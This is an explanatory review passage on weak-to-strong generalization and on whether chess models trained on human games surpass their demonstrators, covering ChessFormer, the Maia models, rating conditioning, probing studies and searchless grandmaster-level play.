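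The models so far learned the task entirely from the record. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that had already learned a great deal elsewhere. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained this teacher on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the teacher's labels, which means that they continued the training of a model that had already learned from a large body of text (its pretraining). To measure success, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers and calculated the performance gap recovered:

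$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 that the teacher's errors cost it nothing. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it.

The results on chess puzzles were mixed. The student saw the moves leading up to a position from Lichess' puzzle collection and had to give the best next move. With teachers only slightly smaller than the student, PGR could exceed 40%. With the smallest teachers it was close to zero, and for a given teacher it fell as the student grew. Training a series of models, each taught by one slightly smaller than itself, improved the results. Some students with very weak teachers did worse on the puzzles than the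 same model without fine-tuning.

The extra knowledge in these experiments also came from people. The chess games in the models' pretraining data were all by players rated 1800 or higher. A student that outplayed the weak teacher it learned from last may therefore still have been much weaker than the players it learned from in pretraining.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, ran a similar chess-puzzle experiment with two families of openly available models, using the smallest model in each family as the teacher. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved and the PGR calculated from those percentages.

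| Student | Teacher's score | Trained on teacher's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9 | 27.0 | 36.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 95% |
| OLMo2-1B | 28.5 | 34.7 | 37.7 | 67% |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 35% |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 38% |

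The largest Qwen3 student solved more than five times as many puzzles as its teacher, and did almost as well as if it had trained on correct solutions. Every model scored zero under the test's conditions before training, so even poor labels may have taught the students what the task was and let them use chess knowledge from pretraining. The OLMo2 teacher was four times as accurate as the Qwen3 teacher, but its larger students recovered little more than a third of the gap between its accuracy and what they would have achieved with correct solutions. This share, called PGR, fell with student size among the OLMo2 models, as Burns and colleagues had found, but not among the Qwen3 models.

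Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained a filter to judge from the teacher's internal activity whether each answer was right. They kept only the answers the filter rated most likely to be right, and about 95% of those were correct. The largest Qwen3 student scored 44.1% after training on these answers, and 48.2% when a chain of students taught one another. Both scores were higher than the score from training on the same number of correct solutions. But the filter had learned from puzzles with known solutions, so the student benefited from more than imitation.

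### Which errors a student copies

Whether a student surpasses its teacher depends a lot on how easily it can learn the teacher's errors, so the teacher's accuracy alone is a poor predictor. Burns and colleagues compared teachers that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but gained little when the errors followed a pattern they could reproduce exactly. In the most extreme test, they made copying trivial by writing the teacher's answer into each question, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

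Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simplified case in which the student can represent only certain patterns and ignores the rest. The teacher's error, *e*, then splits into a part that the student can represent, which it copies in full, and a part *Qe* that it can't, which it filters out. The student's improvement over its teacher, measured in squared error, is

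$$\text{gain}=\lVert Qe\rVert^2-A$$

where *A* is the part of the truth that the student can't represent either. The student wins only if its limitations remove more error than they cause. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about which mistakes pass from teacher to student.

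The gain can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found that in one type of simple network the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. They also found conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

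Training on more of the teacher's labels doesn't always help. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a student and teacher of the same type and found that the student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, it learns too little of the task, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a related danger for students with prior knowledge. The teacher can supply an easy, specialized skill that complements a harder one learned in pretraining, but too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student lose the harder skill. This might explain why the chess models got worse with fine-tuning.

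*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that a student can filter out its teacher's noise, but that gaps in the teacher's knowledge limit the student's performance, because the student discards useful information to agree with the labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines misleading cues, such as the pasture behind most pictures of cows. With enough labels, the student always beat its teacher if unusual examples were equally common in both models' training data, but if they weren't, it could fail even with unlimited labels.

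Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks and found that student models gained more when their answers had less in common with their teachers'. They also found that more capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, which would leave less for one model to correct in another.

Without some correct answers to check against, it may be impossible to tell whether a student is correcting its teacher's errors or copying them. Li and Cai constructed two situations with identical inputs, teachers' labels and trained students, where only the correct answers differ. The student does better than its teacher in one situation and worse in the other.

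## Do chess models trained only on human games beat those humans?

Models trained on the games of weak chess players beat those players, sometimes by several hundred rating points. The advantage shrinks as the demonstrators get stronger. In the Maia models, it disappears somewhere between Lichess ratings of 1500 and 1700, and the model trained on games by 1900-rated players is rated lower than they are.

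### The ChessFormer experiment

The main evidence comes from the ChessFormer models, which Zhang and colleagues trained on Lichess games from January to October 2023. (Chessformer, the architecture behind Maia-3, is a different system.) The archive for those months holds about a billion games. The researchers trained separate models with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model has about 50 million parameters and is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

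The models read the text of the game so far and predict the next character from an alphabet of 32 symbols. They see no board, receive no rules, and can write illegal moves. A model that fails to produce a legal move in five attempts loses the game. At very low temperatures, the five attempts will be nearly identical, so this rule may have caused the greedy versions to lose some games.

Because the model predicts characters, greedy play also isn't quite the vote over moves that the theory describes. Suppose that after 3.Qh5, 35% of players choose 3...g6, 30% 3...Nf6 and 15% 3...Nh6, while the rest move the queen. The most common move is 3...g6, but the most common first character is N, at 45%. A model that always picks the most likely next character writes N, then f6, which allows checkmate.

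To measure strength on the Lichess scale, Zhang and colleagues had levels 1, 3 and 5 of Stockfish play several hundred games against three Maia bots on the site. These games gave the levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, at temperatures from 0.001, which is practically greedy play, to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, slightly below the Lichess average, even though ChessFormer 1300 had learned from players rated up to 300 points higher. ChessFormer 1000 beat its cap by about 450 points and ChessFormer 1300 by 150 to 200. Both exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

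### What greedy play improves

Zhang and colleagues also examined where the improvement came from. They measured what they call favor, the rise in the model's chance of winning from a given position when it plays at low temperature instead of temperature 1. They had ChessFormer 1000 play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of its moves, about 38 per game, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the winning chances after every move.

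| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's first choice | Plays one of its top three | Plays one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain at the lowest temperature was 2.15 percentage points per move, with a margin of error of 0.17. The gain was small in most positions but more than 5 points in a few. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss of material. As the temperature falls, the model's choices converge on that move.

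The gains per move can't simply be summed over a game. Thirty-eight gains of 2.15 points would total 82 points. But a player rated 1450 scores about 36% against an opponent rated 1552, so lowering the temperature can't have added more than 36 points to the model's score. This is probably because Stockfish evaluates positions as a strong player would, whereas ChessFormer often loses its advantage a few moves later.

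Even at the lowest temperature, the model's move differs from Stockfish's first choice in 70% of positions. Many of these moves are probably harmless, but the model still falls far short of the perfect play that the theory predicts when mistakes are evenly spread. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the model removes errors, not that it shows "novel abstract reasoning".

A large gain from lower temperature also doesn't prove that a model is pooling the judgement of many people. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tested a network that had learned from self-play, without human demonstrators. In separate tournaments with the same reference opponent, the network's rating was 2268 with greedy play and 1367 at temperature 1. Sampling from almost any policy occasionally produces a terrible move, which can lose the game. The evidence for transcendence is therefore the comparison with the rating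 cap, which depends heavily on how reliable the ratings are.

### The Maia bots

Similar evidence had existed for several years. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* trained nine networks called Maia to predict human moves, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in a single 100-point rating band. The networks range from Maia 1100, trained on players rated 1100 to 1199, to Maia 1900, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999. Unlike ChessFormer, Maia takes the board and the previous twelve half-moves as input, and it chooses only among legal moves. It always plays its most probable move and doesn't search, so it fits the theory's definition of a greedy imitator.

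Three of the networks play on Lichess as bots. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in their announcement, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, that each Maia plays above the level of its training games. They compared Maia 1100 to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, recorded a blitz rating of 1487 for Maia 1100, almost 300 points above the top of its training band.

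Ratings for the other two bots come from profile pages saved at different times, and the Lichess user mullerrj noted a rating for Maia 1900 in slow games. The table compares each rating with the midpoint of that bot's training band, such as 1150 for Maia 1100.

| Bot | Type of game | Rating | Difference from middle of band | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Blitz | 1402 to 1487 | +252 to +337 | Lichess, Klein |
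| Maia 1100 | Rapid | 1510 | +360 | Lichess |
| Maia 1100 | Classical | 1582 | +432 | Lichess |
| Maia 1500 | Blitz | 1498 | −52 | Lichess |
| Maia 1500 | Rapid | 1662 | +112 | Lichess |
| Maia 1900 | Blitz | 1644 to 1686 | −306 to −264 | Lichess, Lichess |
| Maia 1900 | Rapid | 1782 | −168 | Lichess |
| Maia 1900 | Classical | 1728 | −222 | mullerrj |

Maia 1100 clearly outplays its training band. Maia 1500 does so in rapid games but not in blitz, and Maia 1900 does not in any type of game with a recorded rating. Linear interpolation puts the level at which a Maia only matches its training band near 1500 in blitz and near 1700 in rapid. The blitz figure is close to the rating cap that ChessFormer failed to exceed, although the two systems differ in architecture, input and training data.

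The bots are also much closer together in strength than the players they copy. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 were trained on games by players rated 800 points apart, but the bots are about 160 to 280 points apart in blitz and 272 in rapid.

Maia 1100 also shows that a model can closely resemble its demonstrators and still get better results. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* found that Maia 1100's moves best matched those of players in the 1200 band. Its blitz rating is about 200 points above that band. The bot seems to play in the style of a weak player but with fewer mistakes.

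### How reliable are the ratings?

The Maia bots' ratings change over time. Lichess has shown blitz ratings of 1459 and 1402 for Maia 1100 at different times, and Klein saw 1487. The network was presumably the same throughout, so a reasonable guess is that changes in the opposition can shift a rating by 85 points.

People also choose which bots to play and can return as often as they like. The user mullerrj preferred Maia 1900 to a commercial program because it was easier to beat, and recalled losing only one of 33 games against it. A program that always plays its most probable move is especially vulnerable to repeat opponents, who can reuse a winning line once they find it. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the Lichess bots use opening books, which would reduce this problem but also mean that some of the bots' opening moves don't come from the network.

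Maia's training data included blitz, rapid and classical games, so a band of "1100-rated players" mixes people from three rating pools, and no single type of bot rating matches it perfectly.

These problems also affect ChessFormer's ratings, because Zhang and colleagues used Maia bots to calibrate Stockfish. If Maia's ratings were 100 points too high relative to human players' ratings, ChessFormer's would be too high by about the same amount. ChessFormer 1000 would still be some 350 points above its cap, but ChessFormer 1300 would be only 50 to 100 points above its own. An error in the other direction could mean that ChessFormer 1500 did exceed its cap. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that transcendence happens than of the exact level at which it stops.

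Each rating is also based on only 300 games, most of which provided little information. A model rated 1450 should score about 36 points in 100 games against Stockfish level 1, but only about 10 against level 3 and 2 against level 5. A model rated 1000 should score about 4 against level 1. None of the opponents was weaker than the models, so the ratings of the weakest versions are particularly uncertain. For comparison, *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) puts the margin of error of a chess model's rating at about 50 points after 200 games and 30 after 1,000.

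Some of the gain may come from time pressure rather than from averaging out mistakes. People play badly when they are short of time, and their ratings reflect this. According to Badanin, 24.5% of blitz games on Lichess end because a player's time runs out. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) argues that a model without access to the clock learns a single policy averaged over calm and hurried play, so it is too strong in the situations where humans play worst. Maia had a further advantage because its training data excluded all moves played after either player had less than 30 seconds left, so Maia 1100 learned from the calmer play of 1100-rated players.

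Time pressure can't explain why the gain disappears, though. Maia 1900 was also free of time pressure and still played worse than its demonstrators, so correcting for that advantage would make its shortfall larger.

Few independent tests exist. The closest to a replication is a match Badanin ran in 2026 between the released version of ChessFormer 1500 and CHSM8. CHSM8 has 210 million parameters and was trained on 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or higher. Both models played their most probable legal move, so neither could lose through illegal moves. ChessFormer won 7 games, drew 30 and lost 163, a gap of about 363 rating points.

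CHSM8 scored 1837 against a weakened version of Stockfish, which would put ChessFormer 1500 at about 1474. The 1474 rating is on Stockfish's own scale and can't be compared with a Lichess rating, so it doesn't confirm that the model stayed just below its cap. Badanin also didn't repeat the most important part of the experiment, which is training models on weak players' games and testing whether the models exceed the cap.

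### Do stronger players make less varied mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of variety in its data. In their view, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, so removing those errors leaves 1500-level play. This is less true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one, so there are fewer random errors to remove.

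To test this, they measured how widely players' choices were spread in each position. If a share *f*(*y*|*x*) of players choose move *y* in position *x*, and there are *n* legal moves, the normalized entropy is

$$H(x)=\frac{-\sum_y f(y|x)\,\log_2 f(y|x)}{\log_2 n}$$

The entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and used only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 2,700 to 3,200 positions per dataset. The average entropy was highest for players rated under 1000, lower for those under 1300 and lowest for those under 1500.

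The result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. Positions that recur so often come mainly from openings and endgames, so the measure leaves out most of the middlegame. Entropy also reflects the variety of all moves, including good ones. If 55% of players choose a sound move and 45% fall into a trap, the entropy is the same as if the percentages were reversed, but greedy play always chooses the sound move in the first case and always falls into the trap in the second.

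The three datasets also overlap, because each has a maximum rating but no minimum. The games under 1500 include all those under 1300, so the dataset with the lowest entropy has the widest range of players. A cleaner test would vary the demonstrators' diversity while keeping their strength constant. The Maia results suggest that a model doesn't need a wide range of ratings to beat its demonstrators, since Maia 1100 gained several hundred points over players within a single 100-point band.

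Lack of variety also doesn't easily explain Maia 1900's results. If all the demonstrators always played the same moves, a perfect greedy copy would play exactly as well as they do, so reducing variety in this way can eliminate the gain but can't make the copy worse than its demonstrators. If Maia 1900's ratings are even roughly right, something else must be making it weaker than the players it learned from.

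### Shared mistakes

Mistakes that most players make in the same position could keep a model from beating the humans it imitates, because a model that always chooses the most likely move will make those mistakes every time. There is good evidence that chess players share many of their mistakes. When a player makes a terrible mistake, Maia, a model developed by the University of Toronto CSSLab, predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. The lab points out that blunders would be unpredictable if they were random and weaker players simply made more of them.

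The researchers who built Maia also trained separate networks to recognize positions in which people blunder. On a set in which half the moves were blunders, the best network classified 71.7% of cases correctly, using the position, the players' ratings, the clock and an engine's evaluation. Some positions lead many players to blunder. For positions that occurred repeatedly, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of players would do so.

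Extending the earlier example, with its invented blunder rates, shows how this could reverse the gain. There, greedy play cut the weak players' blunder rate from 3% to 1%, leaving only the shared trap. If stronger players fell into the same trap just as often, it would account for 0.55 percentage points of their blunder rate. If their scattered slips added only 0.25 points, they would blunder on 0.8% of moves in total. Their greedy copy would still blunder on 1%, making it slightly worse than the players it imitates.

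This would explain the Maia ratings only if scattered slips declined faster with skill than shared mistakes do. That seems plausible, but the blunder experiments don't measure it. They show that mistakes are partly predictable, but they don't separate scattered slips from shared mistakes at each rating level.

### Moves that depend on calculation

Another possibility is that the network fails to copy what makes stronger players strong. People look ahead, and better players' moves may depend more on what they see. A model that chooses its move in a single pass through a network has to estimate the result of that calculation from the current position. Klein's game against Maia 1100 ended when the bot captured a pawn and overlooked a simple checkmate threat that he thought most amateurs would have noticed. He blamed the bot's lack of calculation.

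In a broader test, described in *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 gave three of the Maia networks 20,552 tactical puzzles, each of which at least 20,000 people had attempted. When only the first move had to be correct, Maia 1100 performed at a puzzle rating of 1411, Maia 1500 at 1434 and Maia 1900 at 1435. The ratings fell to 1336, 1362 and 1363 when the whole solution had to be correct. Training on players rated 800 points higher therefore raised the model's puzzle rating by at most 27 points.

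Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 chose the same move in only 65% of the positions in their developers' tests. Training on stronger players' games evidently made Maia 1900 play differently, but hardly any better in positions that require calculation.

These puzzles also help distinguish failed copying from mistakes that humans share. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of 1900-rated players and always chose the most popular one would miss a tactic only if a wrong move were more popular than the right one. Players at that level should solve most puzzles rated around 1435, so Maia 1900 seems to miss many moves that its demonstrators would usually play. The argument isn't conclusive, because puzzle ratings are calculated separately from game ratings, and people solving a puzzle know there is something to find. Many might overlook the same move in a blitz game.

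Puzzle scores are also an imperfect guide to playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a chess network whose puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point to 94.9% after further training, while its playing strength didn't improve. This mismatch between puzzle scores and playing strength may be why Maia 1900 is still clearly better than Maia 1100 in actual games.

Maia's limits are less likely to come from a shortage of data or parameters. Its makers note that 12 million games are enough to take Leela, a program with the same type of network that learns from self-play and uses search, from random moves to superhuman play. They also tried a much larger version of Maia but report only a small improvement.

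Network size and text format can't fully explain ChessFormer's results either. Badanin also tested Chess-GPT, which has the same 51 million parameters and also reads games one character at a time, and it played considerably better. It lost to CHSM8 by 166 points, while ChessFormer 1500 lost by 363. The two models may differ in training time as well as in whose games they were trained on.

The pattern also holds for Badanin's other models, which learned from much stronger players. Training CHSM8 further on games between players rated 2200 or higher raised its rating on Stockfish's scale from 1837 to 1890. Badanin then made 14 versions that each imitated one top player, past or present. All were rated within 40 points of 1890, and even the best would score less than 40% against the test opponent, a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000.

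The version trained on the games of Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, moved closest to its player's style and lost the most strength, falling to 1850. Badanin concludes that fitting a particular style reduces strength against an engine. This loss would be expected if a grandmaster's moves often work only with precise follow-up play, and the model copies the moves without the calculation behind them.

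## Does a model that imitates weak players know more than it shows?

The original Maia networks and the ChessFormer models each learned from players in a limited rating range. Newer models use rating conditioning, which means they learn from players of every strength and take a rating as an extra input, so one network can play like a novice or an expert. Experiments on one such model, Maia-2, used positions where the model blunders at the novice setting but finds the best move at the expert setting. Even at the novice setting, the network's internal state usually contained the information needed to find that move. But Maia-2 also learned from strong players' games, which limits what we can infer about transcendence.

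### One network for every rating

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) designed Maia-2 to fix an inconsistency in the original Maia. The original's nine networks were trained separately, so one network might predict that players at its level handle a position correctly while the network for the next level predicts that slightly better players blunder. The original Maia's predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only about 1% of test positions. For Maia-2, a single network trained on 169 million games, the figure was about 27%.

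Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 groups, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each group. It first converts the board into features without using the ratings. The vectors for the player and the opponent then enter the attention layers, which control how the network combines those features. Changing the player's rating alters the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating does so in at most 6%.

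Maia-3 uses the Chessformer architecture, which represents each of the 64 squares separately. Monroe and colleagues designed its attention layers to adapt to the geometry of the position, so that a rook's square can receive information from squares a rook's move away. The network scores a move by pairing the square a piece leaves with the square it reaches. Maia-3's largest improvement over earlier models is in predicting the moves of very strong players, which are more consistent than weak players' moves but harder to model.

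Maia-3 also replaces the 11 rating vectors with two, a "weak" vector at 0 and a "strong" vector at 5000. The vector for a rating *k* is a mixture of them:

$$e_k=\frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}}+\frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

A setting of 1000 is 80% weak and 20% strong, and a setting of 2500 is an equal mixture. The idea comes from Allie, an earlier model described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Learning a separate vector for every exact rating would leave few games for each and ignore that a 1500-rated player is much more like a 1505-rated player than a 2000-rated one.

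### Settings above any human rating

The formula accepts ratings that no human has reached. The released program, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, lets users set the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the temperature separately. But the training data doesn't determine how the model should play at a setting of 4000, so two networks could fit every recorded game equally well and still play very differently there. The strongest players are rated around 3000, which corresponds to a mixture with 60% weight on the strong vector. Monroe and colleagues describe that vector as "engine-level", but training adjusts it only through mixtures for players who appear in the data.

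The setting seems to become unreliable well before that. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, describes Maia-3's rating input as unreliable above 2600. The way Maia-3's developers sampled their training games may explain this. They divided the games into 22 rating groups and sampled the groups as evenly as they could, but all games with an average rating above 2600 are in a single group.

Many of the highest-rated accounts on Lichess also aren't ordinary human players. Before filtering, bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76–98% of Carlson's data from accounts rated 3000 or higher. Unless Maia-3's developers removed such accounts, its highest settings partly imitate engines.

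Carlson's main experiment suggests that Maia-3 misses some of the tactics that the strongest human players calculate. Matilda takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns to adjust their probabilities. On blitz games by verified humans rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. In a smaller comparison on players at that level, a version with Stockfish's evaluations reduced the prediction loss by 10.1%, while an otherwise identical version without them reduced it by 0.5%. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's most probable move failed tactically and the human had avoided it. If Maia-3 does miss what 3000-rated humans calculate, giving it a higher rating as input seems unlikely to fix that.

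Carlson measured how well the models predict human moves, not how well they play, and there seems to be no published match in which Maia-3 played at a setting far above the human range. *UniMaia* provides some evidence from the low end of the scale. It describes a model that takes the desired rating from a written prompt and uses it to adjust a frozen network from the chess engine Leela. At ratings far below any in its training data, the model partly reverted to stronger moves, probably because of the underlying engine network. Maia-3 was trained on Lichess games and has no such network.

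### What the novice setting still encodes

When Maia-2 blunders at its novice setting, the network may have failed to represent something important on the board, or it may have represented it without using it to choose the move. *Playing Dumb* tests these explanations by changing only the rating, with the position and the network's weights held fixed. The researchers, from the group that develops Maia, collected 1,147,280 positions in which the model blunders at the lowest setting but predicts the best move at some higher setting and every setting above that.

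They examined the network with probes, which are simple classifiers, each trained to detect one fact about the board from the network's internal activity, here 1,024 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no. If it is usually right about new positions, the numbers must contain that fact in an easily readable form, although the network may not use it.

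The researchers defined 172 such facts, which they call concepts. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and others cover forks, pins and the safety of the king and queen. In the position after 3.Qh5, for example, the pawn on f7 has two attackers and one defender. A model that plays 3...Nf6 allows mate on that square, but a probe might still detect from the model's internal state that the pawn is in danger.

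Each probe was trained on equal numbers of positions with and without its concept, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were about 96% accurate on average at every rating setting. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across settings was 0.57 percentage points.

The network could still have stored the same facts in a different form at each setting. To check, the researchers applied probes trained at one setting to the network's activity at another. Average accuracy was above 95%, and even probes trained at the highest setting and tested at the lowest were about 93% accurate.

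Some of this stability follows from Maia-2's design. The part of the network that first processes the board never receives the ratings. Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 to output the legal moves in each position at every player rating, so it had to retain much of the relevant information even when imitating novices.

The 172 concepts also leave out planning and other concepts that require looking several moves ahead. In the original Maia-2 paper, probes for simple facts, such as whether a player can capture the queen, were about equally accurate at all rating settings, but probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position became more accurate as the rating rose. At the novice setting, the model therefore seems to keep basic facts about the board but lose some of the information needed to judge who is better.

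### Retraining only the output layer

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's moves. The researchers therefore tested whether the novice setting's internal state contained enough information to choose the best move. They froze the rest of Maia-2 and retrained its output layer, which holds 8.2% of the model's parameters and converts the internal state's 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. Retraining can only change how this layer weights the numbers, so any improvement must come from information already in them.

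The researchers trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. In these positions, the best move dealt with the concept, for example by defending a threatened piece, while the novice setting's move ignored it and blundered. They also tried steering, a gentler intervention. They trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activity into thousands of features, and amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table shows how often each version found the best move in new positions.

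| Rating setting | Original model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original model's 14.4% is low partly because the researchers chose only positions where it blunders at the lower of the two rating settings that make up the lowest band. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well Maia-2 plays at that level in ordinary positions.

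Retraining also made the remaining mistakes less serious. The blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0% at the settings where the original model had missed the best move.

The new output layers might have succeeded by memorizing how the network's activity looks at low settings, so the researchers trained them only on activity from the highest setting. These layers still found the best move in 80.0% of positions in the lowest band.

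On positions selected for other concepts, each retrained output layer did worse on average than the original model in every band except the lowest, so the retraining didn't simply produce a better player. The researchers take this as evidence that each layer uses knowledge of a specific concept.

The test also gave the model considerable help. Each layer was trained and tested on positions where the best move dealt with one known concept. A person who knows that a puzzle's solution involves the pawn on f7 has a much easier task than someone who must first notice the threat. The 82.8% result therefore shows that the information was available, but not that the model could find the right move in a real game, where the relevant concept isn't given in advance.

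### What changes inside the network

If the novice setting keeps most of the basic information, the rating must change what the network does with it. Litman studied this in a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, using moves that fork the king and queen, attacking both at once. Each of the network's eight layers has 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much the score of the forking move changed, then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, to find how deep in the network the relevant computation took place.

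As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved steadily deeper, by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. More than half of the shift for knight forks came between 700 and 1100. These figures come only from positions where the fork was the model's first choice at every setting, so the network reached the same move in a different way.

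One head in an early layer had roughly the same effect at every setting. Other heads in deeper layers, which seem to specialize in knight moves, became four to eight times as influential. Greater confidence in good moves can't explain the pattern, because the computation behind blunders also moved to deeper layers as blunders became less likely.

These results are compatible with *Playing Dumb*, but they complicate the idea that the model has all the same knowledge at the novice setting and simply doesn't use it. The basic facts may be present at every setting, while some specialized processing has much less influence at low ones. Litman didn't find that harder puzzles shifted the computation further, so the deeper layers aren't necessarily calculating more moves ahead.

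A model can also adjust to a player's strength without receiving any ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) studied a language model trained on the text of chess games. A probe of the model's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 much better than the same kind of probe did on an untrained network. The model had evidently learned to estimate skill from the moves so far, which helps it predict the next one. Karvonen also experimented with altering this estimate inside the model.

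### Skill held and skill displayed

A model trained to imitate players of all levels should play badly when the rating input, or the game so far, indicates a weak player. Its results then measure how it imitates weak players and don't set an upper limit on what the same network can do. The same issue arises when people ask a language model to answer as an expert.

This hidden skill is different from transcendence. In *Playing Dumb*, the target moves were moves Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting, which it learned from players rated 2000 and above. Even a perfect score would only have raised the novice setting to the expert setting's level on those positions, so the experiment couldn't reveal more skill than the model already shows when imitating its strongest demonstrators.

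A model trained only on weak players' games, such as Maia 1100, would provide a better test. Researchers could retrain its output layer on Stockfish's best moves and then test it on new positions. If its accuracy rose sharply, and the same procedure helped an untrained network much less, that would suggest a model can learn more from weak players' games than either it or the players normally show.

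## What does grandmaster-level chess without search show?

A network can play chess better than almost all humans without searching, but the best-known example learned from a chess engine, not from human moves. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind first published their study in February 2024 as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". Their network trained on positions from ordinary Lichess games and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site. This is not transcendence, because the network's demonstrator was the engine Stockfish, which is much stronger than the network.

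### From Stockfish's evaluations to a move

The paper's dataset, released as ChessBench, contains the 530 million positions and 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations described earlier. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce the evaluations.

The largest network is a transformer with 270 million parameters. It receives a text description of the board and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's win percentage for that move. Its output is a probability for each of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate and, to a lesser extent, of the bins next to it, so the loss is smaller when a wrong prediction is close to the estimate.

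To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move *y* in position *x* and computes

$$\hat Q(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{128} p_k(x,y)\,z_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the probability of bin *k* and *z*ₖ is the win percentage that the bin stands for. It plays the move with the highest result. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice an 80% chance of being worth 60% and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. The sacrifice then has a value of 48%, and the program prefers a quiet move that the network puts firmly at 52%. Without search, the prediction itself has to account for the opponent's replies.

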